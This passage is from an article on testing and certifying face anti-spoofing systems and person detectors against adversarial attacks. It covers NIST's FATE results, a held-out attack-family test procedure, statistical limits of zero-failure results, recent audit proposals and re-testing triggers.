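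That drop matters because, under the draft, an attack rated above the level of the evaluation doesn't count against the product. A system could pass in March because an attack was rated too difficult, and be vulnerable to it by June. The draft acknowledges that ratings can change over time, so a certificate that excludes attacks as too difficult should list them and their ratings.

The draft also requires the evaluator to try at least ten types of attack at the two higher levels, including some that the product's threat description doesn't list directly. It allows 25 days for the middle level and at least 30 for the highest. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) is the current specification, and its numbers may differ. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) is the first working draft of an international standard.

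### What NIST found when it scored by kind of attack

NIST, the US standards institute, published a large test of this kind in September 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). It covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and used ordinary photographs and videos. NIST tested nine types of attack for evasion, where someone tries not to be recognised, and five of those for impersonation as well. It withheld the test images from the developers.

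Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed photographs, replays, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. Every algorithm had high error rates on other types of attack. One of the best algorithms in the test could therefore still miss many attacks of a particular type.

Results varied even among the attack types that algorithms handled well. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test* that one company's algorithm had an error rate near zero on prints and replays. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Only three algorithms kept false alarms on genuine users below 5% in that test, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*.

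According to the same announcement, prints, replays and silicone masks make up 98% of attack attempts. If that is right, a system that catches every attack of these three types but no others would stop 98% of current attacks. It would also let in everyone who used another method, and people who fail with a photograph have a good reason to try a different method.

All nine types were public knowledge before the test, so none was unforeseen, though some of the algorithms may not have been trained on them. Developers still didn't have full details. Paravision's *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection PAD*, a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, notes that NIST's report doesn't describe some of the types. A developer who doesn't know which types are in the test has more reason to prepare for a wide range of attacks.

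### Measuring the cost of not having seen an attack

NIST's results can't show how much an algorithm suffers from never having trained on a species, because the developers chose their own training data. A leave-one-species-out experiment can. The researcher trains a detector on every species except one, tests it on the missing species, and repeats this for each species in turn. The cost of not having seen species s is

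$$\Delta(s)=\mathrm{APCER}(s\mid s\text{ left out})-\mathrm{APCER}(s\mid s\text{ included}).$$

If the error rate on silicone masks is 2% when the training data includes them and 30% when it doesn't, leaving them out raises the error rate by 28 percentage points. The assessor has to measure both error rates at the same false alarm rate, since a detector that flags more people will also catch more attacks.

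Kumar and Agarwal's patch detectors illustrate how much error can rise on attacks not used in training. The lowest error rates rose from at most 1% on the training patch to an average of between 20% and 23% on the other nine. This test was harsher than leaving out one species, because the system had trained on only one patch, but easier in one respect, because all ten patches belonged to the same attack family.

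### What carries over to other vision systems

A tester of person detectors or traffic-sign readers can use most of this approach. For a security camera, the tester could score each kind of attack separately, report false alarms alongside missed attacks, rate the effort each attack takes, and create their own attacks.

The idea of a species needs some changes for adversarial attacks, however. The recipe for a silicone mask largely determines how good the mask is, but an adversarial patch's effectiveness also depends on which model the attacker optimised it against and how long the search took. The 2025 clothing study showed that a detector can withstand clothing designed to fool an undefended detector and still fail against clothing designed to fool it specifically. A recipe for an adversarial attack therefore has to include the target model and the search settings, as well as the pattern's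 size and material.

Presentation attack detection is also easier than pedestrian detection in one way, because the system can reject a suspicious face and prompt the person to try again, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find the pedestrian.

Attackers also have more freedom against person detectors, because a shirt meant to hide its wearer doesn't have to resemble anything, whereas a mask meant to impersonate someone must resemble that person's face. Digital testing is easier, though. ISO/IEC warn that testers often can't replay old recordings to a biometric system because it may use extra sensors to check for a real finger or face. If a detector takes only ordinary camera images, testers can run it on thousands of attacked images overnight, which leaves more time for physical tests of the worst attacks.

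### A held-out-family test, step by step

The following procedure combines the biometric methods with lessons from the experiments on adversarial attacks. Suppose an assessor is testing a person detector for a security camera.

1. Group the known attacks into families before seeing any results. Eight families might be pixel noise, spatial warps, recolouring, optimised fog and snow, overlaid shapes, patches, clothing textures, and objects added to the scene. If training on one attack gives almost as much protection against another as training on that other attack directly, the two belong together.
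2. Ask the developer to declare every attack used to train the model or choose its settings. The declaration should include any pretrained network the developer started from.
3. Choose several undeclared families at random and withhold them. The developer doesn't learn which families these are. The assessor's own team also creates at least one new attack.
4. Take delivery of the finished model and allow no further changes.
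5. Optimise every attack against this model with its defences switched on. The attacker should know the weights and how the defence works.
6. Run each attack at several strengths, from one that barely affects an undefended detector to one at which people also struggle to do the task. For patches, this means varying the area as well as the contrast.
7. Report a result for each family and put the worst one first, together with the score on clean images and the false alarm rate.

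The assessor has to withhold whole families of attack. Holding back a few patches while the developer trains on others only tests protection within a family, which is usually much easier to achieve. The grouping in the first step matters for the same reason. If an assessor counted each norm as a separate family and withheld ℓ2 noise, a digit classifier trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise would look far more general than it was, because ℓ2 noise lies between the other two.

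The fifth step takes the most skill. If an attack fails, the assessor needs to find out whether the defence is good or the attack is broken. Longer searches, more random starting points and attacks built on a different model all help. If an attack without access to the weights works better than one with access, the second attack is faulty, because extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker.

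It also helps to train a comparison model directly on the withheld attack family that the system handled worst. If the comparison model resists those attacks, the developer can fix the gap. If it fails as well, nobody may yet know how to fix the problem, and the buyer needs some other protection.

This procedure tests one product. To find out whether a training method generalises, researchers have to retrain the model for each attack family they leave out. With eight families, leaving out one at a time takes eight training runs, and leaving out every possible group of three would take 56. At PBCAT's 44 hours per run, eight runs would take about 15 days on the same machine. A developer could reasonably do this once for a new method, but not for every update.

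### How withheld families leak into training

A withheld attack family works as a test only while it has no influence on the model. The test can lose that independence even if developers don't cheat or see any test images.

Repeated testing alone can inflate a detector's score on a withheld attack. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each of which truly finds 60% of people wearing a withheld pattern, and the assessor tests each version on 500 new images. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will score about 64%, and the developer will sell that version and quote its score. If the versions really do differ, the developer will also end up choosing features that help against the withheld family but may not help against anything else.

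Publishing test results can also reveal to developers which attacks to train on. Once a report names clothing textures as the family of attacks with the worst results, every competitor knows what to train on next. A published attack can also enter the training data by accident, because large pretrained models are trained on images collected online, which may include pictures of adversarial shirts and patches. The developer may not know which images such a model was trained on.

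Settings can also leak information about attacks, as may have happened with PBCAT and adversarial clothing. An assessor should count any attack family that influenced the settings as known.

The assessor can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions, giving only a pass or fail for withheld families until the certificate is final, and keeping one family in reserve for a single use. But buyers need to know which attack did the most damage, so the assessor eventually has to name it. Its family then joins the list of known attacks, and the assessor needs a new one. A held-out test is therefore a continuing expense, and its difficulty will probably vary from year to year.

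### What a perfect result can prove

Suppose the system passes everything. If an attack has a failure probability p (the chance that it defeats the system) and the assessor runs n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

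If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials of one attack, its failure rate p is at most about 0.3%. This is a strong result, but it applies only to that attack under the tested conditions.

The trials also have to be independent, and adversarial tests often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 trials use ten printed patches, each photographed 100 times. Photographs of the same patch will tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same patch and m is the number of photographs per patch, the effective number of trials is roughly

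$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 trials provide as much information as about 48 independent ones, and the limit on p rises from 0.3% to about 6%. Photographing 100 different patches ten times each would be equivalent to about 357 independent trials. An assessor with a fixed budget should therefore make more patches and take fewer pictures of each.

More trials of known attacks provide no evidence about other families, so here each family tested counts as one observation. Let q be the share of all attack families that would defeat the system. If the assessor could draw families at random and none of them succeeded, the same formula would apply to q, with the number of families drawn in place of n.

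| Families tested, none successful | Share of families that could still succeed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if a system withstands all eight attack families tested, up to nearly a third of all families could still defeat it. If one of the eight had defeated the system, that limit would be 47%. Running a million trials within each family wouldn't change either figure.

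Even these limits are too optimistic, because nobody can draw attack families at random. There is no complete list to draw from, and assessors choose families they know about and have the resources to run. Published attacks are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly publish the ones that work against existing models. The sample also excludes any attack that somebody designs next year to beat the certified detector.

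The attacker doesn't choose at random either. If 5% of families work and an attacker tries 20 chosen independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An attacker who can study the system in advance needs fewer attempts. So a certificate should not present q as the probability that an attack will succeed. A held-out test is much better at disproving a broad claim, because one successful family is enough.

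PROSAC, the statistical certificate for a named attack, avoids this difficulty by making no claim about other attacks.

### Recent proposals for audits

Three recent proposals deal with parts of the problem, but none includes a held-out-family test.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026) contains the most complete set of audit requirements. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them, and added one more after reading the comments. Several would help an assessor directly. Under these, an audit should state which disturbances it covers, justify what it leaves out, use more than one test method if one isn't enough, and disclose how limited access to the system weakens the conclusion. The added requirement covers outside components such as pretrained models, and would help reveal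 some of the leaks described above.

The main weakness is that an auditor could follow two of the requirements and never try an attack outside the list. The first defines the scope of the audit, and the second has the auditor test the model under the conditions selected in that scope. The buyer could at least see what was missing, which isn't possible with many test reports. But none of the 44 requirements requires the auditor to withhold attacks from the developer.

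The ratings were favourable, with 81.2% agreement overall, but they measure only whether people think the requirements are relevant. Owotogbe and colleagues haven't yet tested the requirements in real audits. They recruited people with relevant experience through GitHub and LinkedIn, and only 8.3% of those invited responded, so the sample probably favours people who already care about robustness.

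AUTO-ART, open-source software that Talluri released in 2026, automates the testing. It includes more than 50 attacks and can report the worst result across several types of attack. Talluri tried it on ten CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard for robustness to ℓ∞ noise. Average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ noise alone, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. By these figures, the gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points, not 23.5 as the abstract states.

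The software can also run spatial attacks and attacks that change an image's content, but the attacks listed for this experiment were all norm-bounded noise. The result therefore shows that a leaderboard score for one kind of noise overstates protection against other kinds of noise. The experiment did not test warps or patches.

AUTO-ART usefully tries to detect broken attacks before running the more computationally intensive tests. It checks the model's gradients and compares attacks that have access to the weights with attacks that don't. But the gradient check can give false alarms, because it flags models whose loss changes steeply as the pixels change, and weak models tend to have steep gradients even if nothing is wrong with the attack. The two models it flagged were also the two least robust of the ten.

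Talluri's own review ranks the belief that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as one of the field's two riskiest assumptions. That concern also applies to AUTO-ART. Any developer can download the software and train against its attacks, so it is a poor source of withheld attacks, though it works well for testing known families.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies situation coverage by listing 22 things that can degrade a car's camera, such as lens scratches, a loose mounting or low light. Each has two or three possible states, and a grid sets out the feasible combinations of these states. Each row of the grid becomes a condition under which the car must, for example, still detect pedestrians near a crossing 50 metres away.

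This makes gaps easy to see, because an untested combination is an empty row. But "malicious attacks" is one of the 22 factors and has only two states, true and false, so a test with one weak patch would fill the "true" rows just as a test with the best adversarial clothing would. An assessor could replace "true" with eight families of attack at six strengths each, but that would expand the factor's grid from 24 rows to 588. The five grids would then allow nearly two billion combinations, too many to test. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the framework without test results and leave choosing the most important combinations to future work.

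Buyers can also compare defences by how well they might cope with new threats. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri score 30 defences on speed, interpretability, resource use and adaptability to novel threats. These scores could help a developer choose a defence, but a product that uses an adaptable method still needs its own tests.

### Monitoring and re-testing

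No test can rule out new attacks, so the certificate needs a plan for when one appears. The main options catch different failures.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts when the detector's output looks unusual | False or unstable detections | People who disappear from the output |
| A second type of sensor | People whom the camera misses | Attacks that also fool the second sensor |
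| Planted tests by staff | Failures against patterns the staff already have | New patterns |
| Re-testing after a new attack appears | Published attacks, before most people use them | Attacks kept secret |

Planted tests deserve more use because they can reveal failures that leave no trace in the detector's log. If a staff member walks past the camera in an adversarial shirt at a known time, the operator can check whether the system detected them. Sixty independent walks without a miss would put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate for that shirt in those conditions.

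Running several detectors together may also help. NIST found that combining algorithms improved detection of presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. The benefit may be smaller when an attacker designs an attack to work on several detectors at once, as Zhang and colleagues did with their clothes.

Re-testing needs clear triggers, or the developer can always decide that a new attack isn't relevant. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, robustness failures and newly reported attack methods. For a vision system, the certificate could make this more specific:

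- Someone shows that a new attack family works on a detector of similar design.
- The developer changes the weights, the numerical precision, the camera or the software that prepares its images.
- A planted test or a real incident reveals a failure that the certificate doesn't cover.
- An attack that the assessor had excluded as too difficult becomes easier, for instance because someone posts a printable file.

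The assessor should run the new attack on the certified version before the developer starts fixing it. Otherwise, owners of existing cameras won't learn whether theirs are vulnerable. If the attack succeeds, the result should be added to the certificate immediately, even if a fix is months away.

Searching the literature more often greatly shortens the delay before an assessor learns of a new attack. If researchers publish attacks evenly through the year, an assessor who searches annually will find a new one six months after publication on average, compared with about two weeks for one who searches monthly. Testing, fixing and installing the update then take more time. A monthly search takes little work compared with any of these steps, so there is little reason to wait a year.

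### Writing the certificate

Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD IAD tests by BixeLab Ingenium* reports that FaceTec passed several levels of testing with a 0 percent attack result. Naming the laboratory and the levels lets readers look up what they involve. But zero failures in 150 independent trials would still be consistent with a failure rate of 2%, so a claim of "0 percent" should come with the number of trials and the attack species tested.

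For a person detector, this sentence would claim far too much:

> This detector is certified robust against adversarial attacks, including attacks it has never encountered.

It gives no attack family, strength or score, and its second half promises something that no set of tests could establish. Li and colleagues' results for PBCAT on Faster R-CNN would support a sentence like this one:

> In digital tests on computer-rendered people, where the attacker knew the defence, this version's AP50 fell from 92.5 to 60.2 under AdvTexture clothing and to 56.4 under AdvCaT clothing. Neither pattern appeared in its training images. This certificate does not cover other clothing.

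The second sentence is much weaker marketing, but a buyer can act on it. It doesn't call the two patterns "withheld", because the developers used results on both to justify their settings. It also gives scores instead of the word "robust", so buyers can apply their own threshold. If a later test finds clothing that lowers the score further, the assessor can add that result without retracting the original claim.
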